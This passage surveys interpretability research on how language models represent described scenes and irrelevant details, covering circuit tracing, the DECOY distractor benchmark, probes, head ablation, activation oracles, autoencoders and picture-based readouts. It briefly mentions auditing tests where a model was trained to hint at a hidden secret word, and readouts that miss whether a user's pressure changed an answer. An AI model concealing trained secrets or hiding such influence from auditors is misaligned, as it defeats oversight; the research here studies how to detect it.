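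*Playing around with circuit tracing*, one person's exploration, applies this method to Qwen3-14B. Its prompts ask for a one-word choice between walking and driving to an unnamed destination, rather than a car wash, a given number of metres away, so no requirement conflicts with choosing by distance.

The model's answer changed from walking to driving at about 6,000 metres. The author made graphs for 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 metres and examined the 562 features that appeared in all three. In the first layers, some features responded to numbers with units. Deeper in the model, others responded to particular distances, and deeper still, to travelling a distance. At the answer position, the middle layers had features for broad subjects such as public transport and dependence on cars, and features for the words "walk" and "drive" appeared only in later layers. The author found few features that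 seemed to represent a distance as walkable.

Strengthening the public transport features made the model favour walking more at every distance, and reversing them made it favour driving. The car dependence features had the opposite effect. When the choice was between cycling and driving, the same features pushed the model towards or away from cycling. When it was between walking and cycling, their effect was small and inconsistent. The features therefore seem to be about whether to drive rather than about walking in particular.

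The author labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, and kept only the features common to all three graphs. This selection favours broad features over ones for specific distances. Some of the influence in the graphs came from error terms, which stand for what the approximation misses.

These features suggest how the car wash question could affect the answer without any inference. In *The Model Says Walk*, the same model, Qwen3-14B, had log-odds of walking that were on average 7.1 nats lower for the car wash than for a coffee shop. Something about the car wash prompt clearly affects the model's decision, so routing can't have failed completely. But the effect might come only from the word "car", which could activate features associated with driving whether or not the car has to be there. A graph for the gift card errand would help to check this, because that prompt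 also mentions a car wash.

### Looking for the car itself

The most direct test would be to probe a model's hidden states for the car's location, but no study appears to have done this. The probe in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* had to find a single pattern shared by every kind of requirement, from cars that must be present to shops that are closed. Even if it detected a requirement, it would not show where the model represents the car as being.

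The nearest attempt is Jo's *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026). Jo put the car wash question to Qwen3-8B under five system prompts, with thinking on and off. Of 210 answers, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving. Even when told that the car was in the driveway, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled answers. With the adviser prompt and the STAR template but no facts about the user, every answer recommended walking. The same combination had worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Jo's first experiment.

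The driveway result doesn't show whether the model failed to infer that the car must move or inferred it and didn't use it. In one answer to a prompt that didn't give the car's location, the model's reasoning included "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe" but didn't settle where the car was.

Jo then examined 22 of the answers with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states, and asked it whether the model was going to say walk or drive. Reading the hidden states just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 (68%), compared with 4 of 23 clear readings (17%) on unrelated texts. It answered "walk" for five of the six answers that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it.

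In eight readings, the oracle received tokens that included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". It still answered "walk" in five of them, so it wasn't just repeating nearby words. But the oracle is itself a version of Qwen3-8B. If it could recover the user's question from the hidden states, it might have answered the question itself and made the same mistake. That would also explain why it said "walk" for answers that ended in "drive". The unrelated texts can't rule this out because they contain no walk-or-drive question, but a test using such a question with a different errand could. In either case, the oracle reports a likely answer rather than a location.

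A direct test could start by training a probe on many texts that state where a car is, then checking it on texts that only imply the location. If the probe showed the car at home in the car wash question just as clearly when the model answers "walk" as when it answers "drive", the failure would probably lie in how the model uses the location. If the probe instead showed the car at the car wash, the model would have represented the scene incorrectly. If the probe found no location, the result would be harder to interpret, because Tang and colleagues found that models often leave such facts spread across earlier tokens until a question requires them.

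Patching could then test whether the answer depends on the car's location. The patched hidden state could come from a text that says the car is already at the car wash and asks no question, so that the state doesn't already encode an answer. Copying the state for the car's location from that text should make a model that uses the location more likely to recommend walking. A model that treats the trip as an ordinary errand should give the same answer as before.

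## Irrelevant details and changed quantities in physics problems

An object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s across a laboratory whose floor has an area of 10 m². Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 J, which doesn't depend on the floor's area. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B this problem with floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m². The model answered 36 J every time, but the log-probability it assigned to that answer was 1.03 nats lower for the largest floor than for the smallest, which means the probability was only about 36% as high.

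Counting only correct answers would not reveal this. The problem comes from DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families, each with four versions of one problem that differ in a single detail.

### How a solver certifies that a detail is irrelevant

For the car wash pairs, people checked that each edit had changed only what it was meant to change. DECOY uses a computer algebra program instead. The researchers write each problem as an equation before writing any text. The program solves the equation for the answer and lists the variables left in the solution, which for kinetic energy are mass and speed. The floor area isn't among them, so changing it can't affect the answer. The program also substitutes the numbers and checks the result against the answer key.

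The proof covers the equation but not the English sentence. If a prompt's wording suggested that a second machine was connected to the first, the solver wouldn't detect this. Mishra and colleagues plan to have people check whether the details also read as irrelevant, but haven't done so yet.

To measure a family's sensitivity, they take the first version as a baseline and find the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer y among the other three:

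S = max over j of [log p(y | version 1) − log p(y | version j)]

A model that used only the relevant quantities would have S = 0. A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, meaning the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more. The researchers fixed this threshold before training any probes. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the three kinds of detail.

| Kind of detail | Example | Families scored | Sensitive | Average S |
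|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity | The temperature of a wall, in a problem about circular motion | 35 | 34% | 0.52 |
| A quantity in the same units as the answer | The torque of a separate wrench | 100 | 53% | 1.33 |
| The relevant quantity in other units | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% | 9.02 |

The last kind isn't really a distraction. When the prompt asks for a power in watts, a model can copy "200 W" but has to convert "0.2 kW", so a lower probability may only reflect that extra step. Without those five families, Qwen's overall rate would be 48% instead of 50%.

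S also doesn't count increases in probability. If a larger floor had made 36 J more likely, the family would have counted as stable, even though the floor would still have affected the model's output.

### How often irrelevant details mattered

Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families scored (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B on 32 (22.9%). Both were sensitive on only 25, which Mishra and colleagues take as a sign that sensitivity depends on the combination of model and problem. But if the two models' results were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 16 families (70 × 32/140), so some problems seem to affect both models.

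A larger model trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was sensitive on 27.1%. It was stable on 36 of the 53 families where a quantity in the same units had affected Qwen. The researchers scored the answer at the end of the prompt, before the model could write any reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning helps. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

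### Distractors close to the answer

Irrelevant numbers had the largest effects when they nearly matched the answer. In one problem, a force of 20 N acts at 60 degrees to a lever arm of 0.4 m, so the torque is 0.4 × 20 × sin 60° = 6.928 N·m. The prompt also includes a different torque, produced by an isolated wrench in the next workshop.

| Other wrench's torque | Qwen: log-probability of 6.928 | Qwen's answer | Llama: log-probability of 6.928 | Llama's answer |
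|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −45.5 | 13.86 | −32.9 | 8 |
| 6.9 | −55.6 | 6.84 | −34.9 | 8 |
| 10.0 | −45.0 | 8.0 | −32.2 | 8 |
| 14.0 | −46.5 | 8.0 | −33.1 | 8.0 |

Both models gave the correct answer, 6.928, its lowest probability when the other torque was 6.9. For Qwen, the probability fell by 10.03 nats, a factor of about 23,000, but it started at around 10⁻²⁰, so Qwen had almost no chance of writing 6.928 in any version. Both models were wrong all four times, usually because they ignored the angle (0.4 × 20 = 8). Qwen's most accurate answer was 6.84, 1.3% too low, which it gave with the 6.9 distractor. S measures the probability of one exact string, and here it indicated the most harm in the version that Qwen answered most accurately.

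Near matches may matter because the model partly copies numbers from the prompt. A model that writes numbers digit by digit can start 6.9 and 6.928 the same way, and a tendency to copy would favour stopping after the 9. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that when researchers put a wrong number at the end of two small models' arithmetic reasoning, the models gave that number as their answer about 95% of the time if it was one away from the correct answer, and 87 to 88% of the time if it was random. The models therefore copied most wrong numbers, and closeness made copying only a little more likely.

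An irrelevant number doesn't have to be close to have an effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, put a sentence about a slot machine before multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the sentence contained either 15 or 49, and both numbers were also among the options. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, low numbers reduced the log-odds of the correct option over the slot machine's number by an average of 3.7 nats, and high numbers by 7.1, compared with a version that had a string of X's instead of the number. In Llama-3.1-8B the reductions were 0.8 and 1.4, so Qwen was again more easily affected.

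The effect of an irrelevant number also depends on what it describes. In the mathematics word problems of *DAGGER* (2026), the most disruptive additions were quantities belonging to something related to the subject of the question. Even models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy when the problems contained distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and made models reason for longer. These results fit DECOY's higher rate for details in the same units as the answer, since the units alone don't rule them out.

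Numerical closeness explains only a few of DECOY's results. Its correlation with S across 100 families was only 0.074, so the effect comes from a few near matches and doesn't grow steadily as the numbers get closer. Closeness also doesn't explain the kinetic energy problem, where the 1.03-nat fall occurred at a floor area of 80, even though 40 was the area nearest to 36.

Copying can't be the full explanation. In another problem, the correct answer is 18 N, and its log-probability fell by 2.30 nats when an irrelevant wall temperature was 18 °C. Copying the 18 should have made the correct answer more likely. The cause could be formatting, because the paper writes the answer as "18.0 N" and the temperature as "18", and a model that copied "18" would make "18.0 N" less likely.

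### Predicting sensitivity with a probe or with output probabilities

Measuring S requires several versions of a problem and the correct answer. A probe that predicted S from hidden states would let a developer flag unreliable answers before the model gave them. Mishra and colleagues trained such a probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of Qwen's 28, averaged over the four versions. They tested it on one family at a time, training it on the other 134 each time.

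They compared the probe with several cheaper predictors, including the entropy of the model's output at the same token. If the model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. A small classifier trained on the same families used the entropy to make a prediction.

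| Predictor | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for whether the model answers correctly | Hidden states | 0.766 |
| Probe for sensitivity | Hidden states | 0.760 |
| Entropy | Next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Check for different answers to two versions | Two responses | 0.668 |
| Word classifier | The prompt | 0.651 |
| Chain-of-thought classifier | The model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
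| Another language model's judgement | The problem | 0.480 |

The probe scores 0.033 higher than entropy, but the 95% interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so 135 families are too few to show which is better. If the researchers had compared the probe only with the word classifier, as many studies do, it would have seemed to detect something that can be measured only from hidden states. Since it scores about the same as entropy, the probe may mostly detect how uncertain the model is about its next token. That would be unsurprising, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the same token's state ten layers later.

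The probe may also partly detect difficult problems, because a probe trained only to predict correct answers did just as well. After the researchers removed what the correctness probe could explain, the sensitivity probe still scored 0.738, so it detects more than difficulty. Its mistakes suggest that it recognises types of problem. It gave one Ohm's law family a 97% chance of being sensitive, although S was exactly zero. The family resembled sensitive ones but lacked a number close to the answer.

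Another result casts doubt on how far the probe generalises. The probe scored 0.750 when the researchers tested it on whole areas of physics left out of its training. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the average score was still 0.734, instead of the expected 0.5 or so. Something in that test evidently produces high scores even when the labels carry no real information about sensitivity.

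Probes and simpler predictors often get similar scores. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a Qwen3 model's long mathematical reasoning would end in a correct answer. Their probe scored 0.81, while a classifier that used features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.77 to 0.78. They had decided in advance that a probe needed a lead of 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, and their probe's lead was smaller. DECOY's probe would also miss that margin.

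In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a simpler method, using the model's own output probabilities, for identifying wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. The simpler method did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.752 and the probe scored 0.671. Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have an advantage because they work before the model has written anything. In DECOY, the entropy is also available before the model writes anything.

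Not all results agree with this. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a difficulty probe predicted the robustness of a model's answers better than the problem's length or familiarity did, though the validation sets were small. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a demanding standard for such comparisons, in which a probe is tested against the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts.

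### Switching off four attention heads

To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues took 20 families in which a distractor in the same units strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off four attention heads at layer 16 and measured S again. Their score is the share of the original fall that disappeared:

recovery = (S before − S after) / S before

A recovery of 1 means the fall is gone. The average recovery was 1.870, so the intervention overshot. In a family with an original S of 2 nats, a recovery of 1.870 would give a new S of −1.74. The correct answer would then be at least 1.74 nats more likely in every other version than in the first.

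If recoveries above 1 are capped at 1, the average is 0.969, so the fall disappeared almost completely in nearly all the families. But the capped average overstates how well the intervention worked, because the model still responded to the distractor afterward, in the opposite direction, which S doesn't measure. If the model had learned to ignore the distractor, its recovery would have been close to 1 without a cap.

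The controls show that the effect is specific to those heads. In some controls, the researchers inserted activations from a different problem instead of switching the heads off.

| Intervention in Qwen2.5-7B | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Four heads off, layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Head 11 alone off, layer 16 | 1.848 |
| Head 11 alone off, layer 15 | 0.540 |
| Head 11 alone off, layer 17 | −0.049 |
| Activations from a problem whose distractor had little effect | 0.590 |
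| Activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| The same procedure at layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Random changes of equal size, layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |

Head 11 accounts for nearly all of the effect. Switching off the four heads didn't make the model worse at physics in general, since its accuracy on 40 other families went from 70.0% to 71.3%. The researchers seem to have chosen the heads using the same 20 families, which would inflate the result. But the intervention also worked on five other families with irrelevant quantities in different units. It mostly failed on five families that restated a quantity in other units, which supports treating restated quantities as a separate problem.

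The finding is limited to one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery from switching off several heads was 1.748, but its 95% interval ran from −3.5 to +6.7. In the DeepSeek model, the recovery was 0.086. Owusu and colleagues explained the effect of the slot machine numbers much better with pathways between components than with individual components. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the pathways scored 0.97 for high numbers and the components 0.63, on a scale where 1 is best. So a single head may not control the influence of irrelevant numbers in general.

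The probe was much less useful for changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states in 30 stable families, only 37% became sensitive, even at the largest strength they tried. Replacing the last prompt token's whole hidden state at layer 16 also had little effect (a recovery of 0.108). The digits of the answer come after that token and can still attend to the distractor directly. So the distractor's effect doesn't necessarily pass through the token where a probe can predict it.

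### Confidence and the represented scene

A shift in confidence doesn't show that the model represents a different scene. The floor is larger in the last version of the kinetic energy problem, so an accurate representation of the laboratory would also differ. It would be an error to represent the object as heavier or faster because of the floor. Nobody has tested for this, but a researcher could train probes to read the mass and speed and compare the readings across the four versions.

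The lower probability could also arise after the model has represented everything correctly. The number 80 might take some probability from 36 when the model produces its answer, or some probability might move from "36.0 J" to "36 J", which means the same thing.

A low S isn't evidence of an accurate representation either. A model that gave 36 J the same probability whatever the object's speed would get a perfect score of zero. Llama was less sensitive than Qwen on the torque problem, but it always answered 8. DECOY never changes a relevant quantity, so it has no equivalent of the Removed questions in the car wash pairs. If the speed were raised to 7 m/s, for example, the kinetic energy would be 49 J, and the probability of 36 J should fall sharply. Comparing that fall with the one caused by a larger floor would show how well a model distinguishes relevant quantities from irrelevant ones.

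### Edits that should change the answer

Buehler (2026) uses edits of this kind in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, a July 2026 study that tested a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family on 60 relations from materials science. Raising the first quantity increases the second in some relations, decreases it in others, and has no effect in a third group. Grain size and strength, for example, have an inverse relation, since metals with smaller grains are usually stronger.

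For each relation, Buehler compared two prompts that differed only in the direction of the change, such as whether the grains grow or shrink. He subtracted one hidden state from the other and checked whether the difference matched the relation given in the prompt. The difference had the correct orientation for 39 of the 40 relations that have a direction. The relations with no effect fell between the direct and inverse ones, as they should. Controls based only on the words did little better than chance.

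Individual hidden states gave much weaker evidence. In a separate set of 72 prompts, those about the same physical mechanism had similar hidden states, but comparisons between the numbers in the prompts explained this similarity as well as a representation of the physics did.

A simplified picture shows why the difference can reveal more. Let s be +1 if the first quantity rises and −1 if it falls, and let k be +1 for a direct relation, −1 for an inverse one and 0 for no effect. Suppose the hidden state is

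h = c + su + skv

where c contains everything the two prompts share, u is the direction for the stated change and v is the direction for its consequence. Subtracting the state for a fall from the state for a rise gives

h(rise) − h(fall) = 2u + 2kv

The shared term c, which includes the topic and most of the wording, cancels. The term 2u, which comes from words such as "grow" and "shrink", is the same for every relation. Only the last term depends on the physics, and it changes sign between direct and inverse relations. In a single hidden state, a large c could easily hide this last term.

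Compared with a shift in confidence, this is better evidence that the model represents a physical relation, because a model responding only to the wording would show the same movement for direct and inverse relations. But the same pattern would appear if v represented the answer the model is about to give, such as "stronger", rather than the metal's condition.

Buehler also changed the hidden states, and in all 12 matched cases the interventions could make the physically correct answer either more or less likely. States copied from one prompt to another kept their effect across different mechanisms and answer formats. The model therefore uses some of the information in these states when it answers. The transfer between mechanisms suggests that at least part of this information is a general signal, such as "increases" or "decreases", since a state that described only the grains in a metal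 shouldn't affect a question about a different mechanism.

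## Translating hidden states into words and pictures

A linear probe trained to tell whether a car is at home or at a garage converts any hidden state into a probability for each place. If the model represents the car as at the car wash, or doesn't represent its location at all, the probe still divides the probability between home and garage. Anthropic pointed out in December 2025 that a researcher who wants to know something else has to train another probe. Even the right probe may fail when the prompt's wording changes.

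Other tools turn a hidden state into free text, a list of words or a picture. Their output could reveal something nobody thought to test for, such as an assumption that the user owns a second car. But this output is harder to score than a probe's, and some of its content may come from the tool instead of the hidden state.

### Readouts in words

An activation oracle, the kind of tool Jo used on the car wash question, is a copy of a language model that researchers train further to answer questions about hidden states. They take a hidden state h from the original model and give the oracle a prompt containing a placeholder token and a question. In an early layer, they rescale h to the length of the placeholder's state, r, and add the two. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives the result as r + |r|h/|h|. Anthropic trained its oracles on questions about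 hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about the words before or after a token. In one auditing test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle had to answer "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four such tests.

A natural language autoencoder works without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it in May from two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state h in place of a word and writes a short description, z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the hidden state. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written, because otherwise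 the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then trained the pair to reduce the average of

|h − reconstruction(z)|²

The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states. To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, the researchers took the description for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and changed its mention of a rabbit to a mouse. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the outputs. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

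The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July, turns a hidden state into a list of words without using a second language model. The researchers measure how small changes to a hidden state at one layer affect the model's final-layer states, then average these effects over many texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying a hidden state h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the lens finds "spider" when Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed its answers about the capital, language,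 continent and currency, so the model uses the same pattern to answer different questions.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. This seriously limits what it can show about a described scene, because "car", "home" and "wash" could all score highly whether the car is at home or already at the car wash. The readings can also be noisy. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar hidden states, fits a separate matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

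### Drawing a hidden state

A picture can show an object together with its colour or condition, which a list of words can't easily do. In November, *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) introduced the V-lens, which produces pictures from hidden states using models that can both answer questions and generate images. The image generator in these models can already use hidden states computed from text, so the researchers didn't need to train a decoder.

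One of their questions is "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The four main models all answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. To draw what the hidden state for "animal" contains, the researchers follow these steps:

1. They run the model on the question and record the hidden state h for "animal" as it enters a chosen layer, ℓ.
2. They rescale h so that it resembles a typical hidden state at another layer, R.
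3. They give the model a separate request, "a photo of a thing", and replace the hidden state for "thing" at layer R with the rescaled one.
4. The remaining layers process the altered request, and the model draws a picture, in this case of an elephant.

The rescaling is necessary because hidden states at different layers have different averages and spreads. The researchers subtract the average state at layer ℓ, leaving x = h − μ_ℓ, and then compute

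v = μ_R + s_R · Dx/|Dx|

D rescales each number in the list from its usual spread at layer ℓ to its usual spread at layer R. If a number typically varies by 2 at layer ℓ and by 6 at layer R, a deviation of 1 becomes 3. Dividing by |Dx| and multiplying by s_R puts the result at a typical distance from μ_R, the average state at layer R. These statistics all come from ordinary text, so no part of the procedure is fitted to pictures. Subtracting the average makes a large difference in some models. BAGEL's pictures showed the unnamed object in 10 of 35 questions with that step and in none without it.

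To choose R, the researchers inserted the hidden states for 12 common nouns, such as "piano", at various layers. They picked the latest layer at which all 12 pictures were recognisable. This was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL and layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2.

The researchers usually drew each hidden state three times from different random starting points. Three other models judged the main subject of each picture, and a hidden state counted as correct if at least two judges recognised the right subject in at least two pictures. Three people who checked 600 pictures each agreed with the judges at least 88% of the time.

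### The same word in different contexts

Braun and colleagues tested whether the pictures depend on context or show only a word's usual meaning. Some sentences used one word in two senses, such as a furry bat asleep in an attic and a wooden bat among baseball equipment. They also wrote pairs of questions that describe different objects but end the description with the same word. For example, "tusks" could end a description of an elephant or a walrus, without the question naming the animal. A third test used the pronoun "it", following "A candle and a sandwich were on the table" with either "He ate it" or "He lit it".

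The table shows how often both pictures in a pair were correct. The half point comes from averaging two sentence orders.

| | Words with two meanings (of 20) | Unnamed objects (of 30) | Pronouns (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 8 | 16 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The results for words with two meanings are good evidence that the pictures depend on context. The pictures usually failed for the unnamed objects, which are closer to the problem of an unstated car location because the model has to infer something from the description. The scores for BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 weren't statistically distinguishable from chance.

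Even a correct picture doesn't prove that the hidden state already contained the inferred object. In BAGEL, 20 layers remain after the researchers insert the state, and those layers might derive "elephant" from a state that contains only "biggest land animal". Show-o2 has only one layer left at that point, so its pictures are better evidence of what the state contained.

A wrong picture doesn't show that the information is missing either. On texts like the one about the candle, BAGEL named the right object 78% of the time when asked, although its pictures for "it" almost never showed the right object in both versions.

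Colour was also hard to recover from a single hidden state. After "The car was painted bright red. Later I looked at it", the state for "it" never produced correctly coloured pictures for both colours in a pair. When the researchers also inserted the state for "red", Show-o2 succeeded in five of eight new pairs. So the model may not have combined the object and its colour in the state for "it". This would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that facts about a scene often remain spread across earlier tokens.

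The results also depend on the layer and the tool. In 16 questions like the one about Africa, pictures made from the description's last word at layer R showed the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time. At the same word and layer, three methods of reading out words, including a Jacobian lens, ranked the object's name in their top ten for at most four questions per model. The comparison favours the pictures somewhat, because the judges chose from a short list that included the object. At later tokens in HunyuanImage-3.0, however, one of the word readouts found the object in 8 of 12 questions, while the pictures showed it in only one.

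### Training a hidden state with pictures

The pronoun failures led Braun and colleagues to try what they call lens tuning. They have the model draw the right object, such as a sandwich, and mix the picture with random noise. The image generator then has to separate the noise from the picture, guided by the hidden state for "it". Training changes only small additions to the text layers before layer R and leaves the generator fixed, so the error can fall only if the hidden state for "it" becomes a better guide to drawing a sandwich.

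On new texts, the share of pairs with both pictures correct rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The training used the same lens that produced these figures, so a large improvement is unsurprising and doesn't by itself show that the models understood the pronouns better. The table compares the pictures with text answers to kinds of question that weren't used in training.

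| | BAGEL, pictures | BAGEL, answers | SenseNova-U1, pictures | SenseNova-U1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 76% | 11% | 82% |
| After training on text answers | 2% | 91% | 16% | 91% |
| After lens tuning | 86% | 76% | 94% | 78% |

Training on text improved the answers but had little effect on the pictures, and lens tuning did the reverse. The information that makes a sandwich appear in the picture can therefore differ from the information the model uses to answer. Researchers find the same with probes, which can decode information that the model doesn't use.

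### Stories in which an event changes an object

The V-lens study also contains what may be the closest test of these tools on described physical scenes. It uses 40 pairs of stories in which an event changes an object in one version but not the other. In one pair, a slice of white bread spends three minutes either in the toaster or in its bag, and the question is "Is the slice of bread now white or brown?"

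A story counted as correct only if the model also gave the right answer with the options reversed, as "brown or white". Before training, Show-o2 answered 48 of the 80 stories correctly with the options in the original order and 53 with them reversed, but only 29 in both orders. In 43 stories, reversing the options changed whether the answer was right.

This effect must arise after the model has processed "bread" in the question. The options come later in the sentence, so the hidden state for "bread" is identical in both versions. The V-lens would produce the same picture from it, even though rewording the question changes the answer.

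Before training, Show-o2's pictures showed the right condition in 42 stories (52.5%) and the wrong one in 33. Each pair has one story for each condition, so a model that always drew white bread would score 50%. The event apparently made little difference to what the V-lens could draw.

The researchers then applied lens tuning to the word for the object in the question. Some training runs used pictures of the object in its correct condition, and others used pictures of it in the wrong condition. The table gives averages over three runs on the 80 stories.

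| | Correct answers | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o2, untrained | 36.3% | 52.5% |
| Show-o2, trained on right pictures | 49.6% | 73.3% |
| Show-o2, trained on wrong pictures | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0, untrained | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0, trained on right pictures | 50.8% | 64.6% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0, trained on wrong pictures | 47.5% | 45.8% |

Surprisingly, training on pictures alone improved the models' text answers. But they got about ten more stories right, all of which they had been trained on, and the gain varied between runs. Show-o2 got 33 stories right after one run and 48 after another.

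Training on the wrong pictures is the more informative test of whether a model's answers depend on what its pictures show. After this training, Show-o2 drew the wrong condition for 49 to 56 of the 80 stories but still answered 27 or 28 correctly, compared with 29 before. Its answers should have become much worse if they depended on what the pictures showed. HunyuanImage-3.0's answers improved after both kinds of training, so the content of the pictures may not have been the main reason for the improvement.

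A patching test gives some evidence that the trained states matter. On a second set of 56 stories, the researchers copied the hidden states for the object's name from a lens-tuned Show-o2 into the original model, at every layer. Correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49, so the original model could use something in those states. It isn't clear that this was the object's condition, because the test had no comparison using states from a model trained on other pictures.

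Braun and colleagues say they haven't established that the V-lens can reliably read numbers, relations or abstract ideas, and whether a car is at home or at the car wash is a relation between an object and a place. A driveway in the background of a picture could come from the language model, or just from the image generator's tendency to draw cars in driveways.

### Reading the effect of a user's opinion

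When a user states an opinion and the model agrees, the conversation doesn't show whether the user changed the model's answer, but a readout of the hidden states might. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this on two released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

Sood asked each model survey questions about opinions, once normally and once with some form of pressure. In one version, the user introduced themselves, for instance as a 42-year-old teacher from Ohio, and said which option they would choose. Another version included a claim that most people in a survey had chosen a certain option. Sood counted the model as influenced if its answer changed to the suggested option. The autoencoder then described the hidden state of the last token in the pressured prompt, and a simple classifier used the words in that description to predict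 three things.

| What the classifier had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which option the user favoured | 0.814 |
| Which option the model chose | 0.992 |
| Whether the pressure changed the model's answer | 0.601 |

The last score is barely above chance, and the model's answer alone predicted the change slightly better (0.616). A linear probe on the same hidden states scored 0.683. When the pressure came from the survey, the probe outscored the descriptions by much more, 0.859 to 0.577.

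The probe had an advantage because Sood trained it specifically for this question. It may also have detected a weak preference rather than a record of the change, since a model with no strong preference is easier to influence. But the result shows that the hidden states contained useful information missing from the descriptions, or at least from the words the classifier could use.

Sood suggests that the autoencoder's training never rewards descriptions for including whether the user had changed the model's answer. To check, Sood added a sentence about this to each description. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, which fits the explanation.

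Denamganaï found a similar gap using multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the hidden state whether the hint had caused the model's answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its effect.

These prompts contain opinions and exam-style questions rather than physical scenes, but the car wash question is a close equivalent. A description could accurately mention washing a car, a distance of 50 metres and the answer "walk" without showing whether the distance caused the answer.

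### Repeated prompts and invented details

Readouts can seem informative just because they repeat the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. A tool that has learned to predict the words near a token can reproduce those words without revealing anything else about the hidden state.

Tests with secret words partly answer this objection. In that paper's version, three copies of a model receive the same text, but each has learned to hint at a different word. A tool that only reproduced the text couldn't identify each copy's word. This shows that readouts can contain information that isn't in the prompt, but not that they do so in any particular case. For most described scenes, the prompt already contains nearly everything a readout could correctly mention.

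A subtler problem is that the tool may infer things that the original model didn't. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An activation oracle might make that inference itself, and its answer would be correct about the user but would misreport what the model had inferred. Jo's results have the same weakness.

Autoencoder descriptions also contain made-up details. In the couplet example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the text's general subject, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding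 with another method.

This advice is less useful for physical scenes, where a description may get the theme right but a crucial detail wrong, such as whether the car is at home or at the car wash. Denamganaï tested this kind of distinction by having a language model choose between a true account of a conversation and false versions in which one or two claims had changed. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched an uninformed baseline and 100% was perfect. The language model scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself, but with only the autoencoder's description it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation a hidden state came from.

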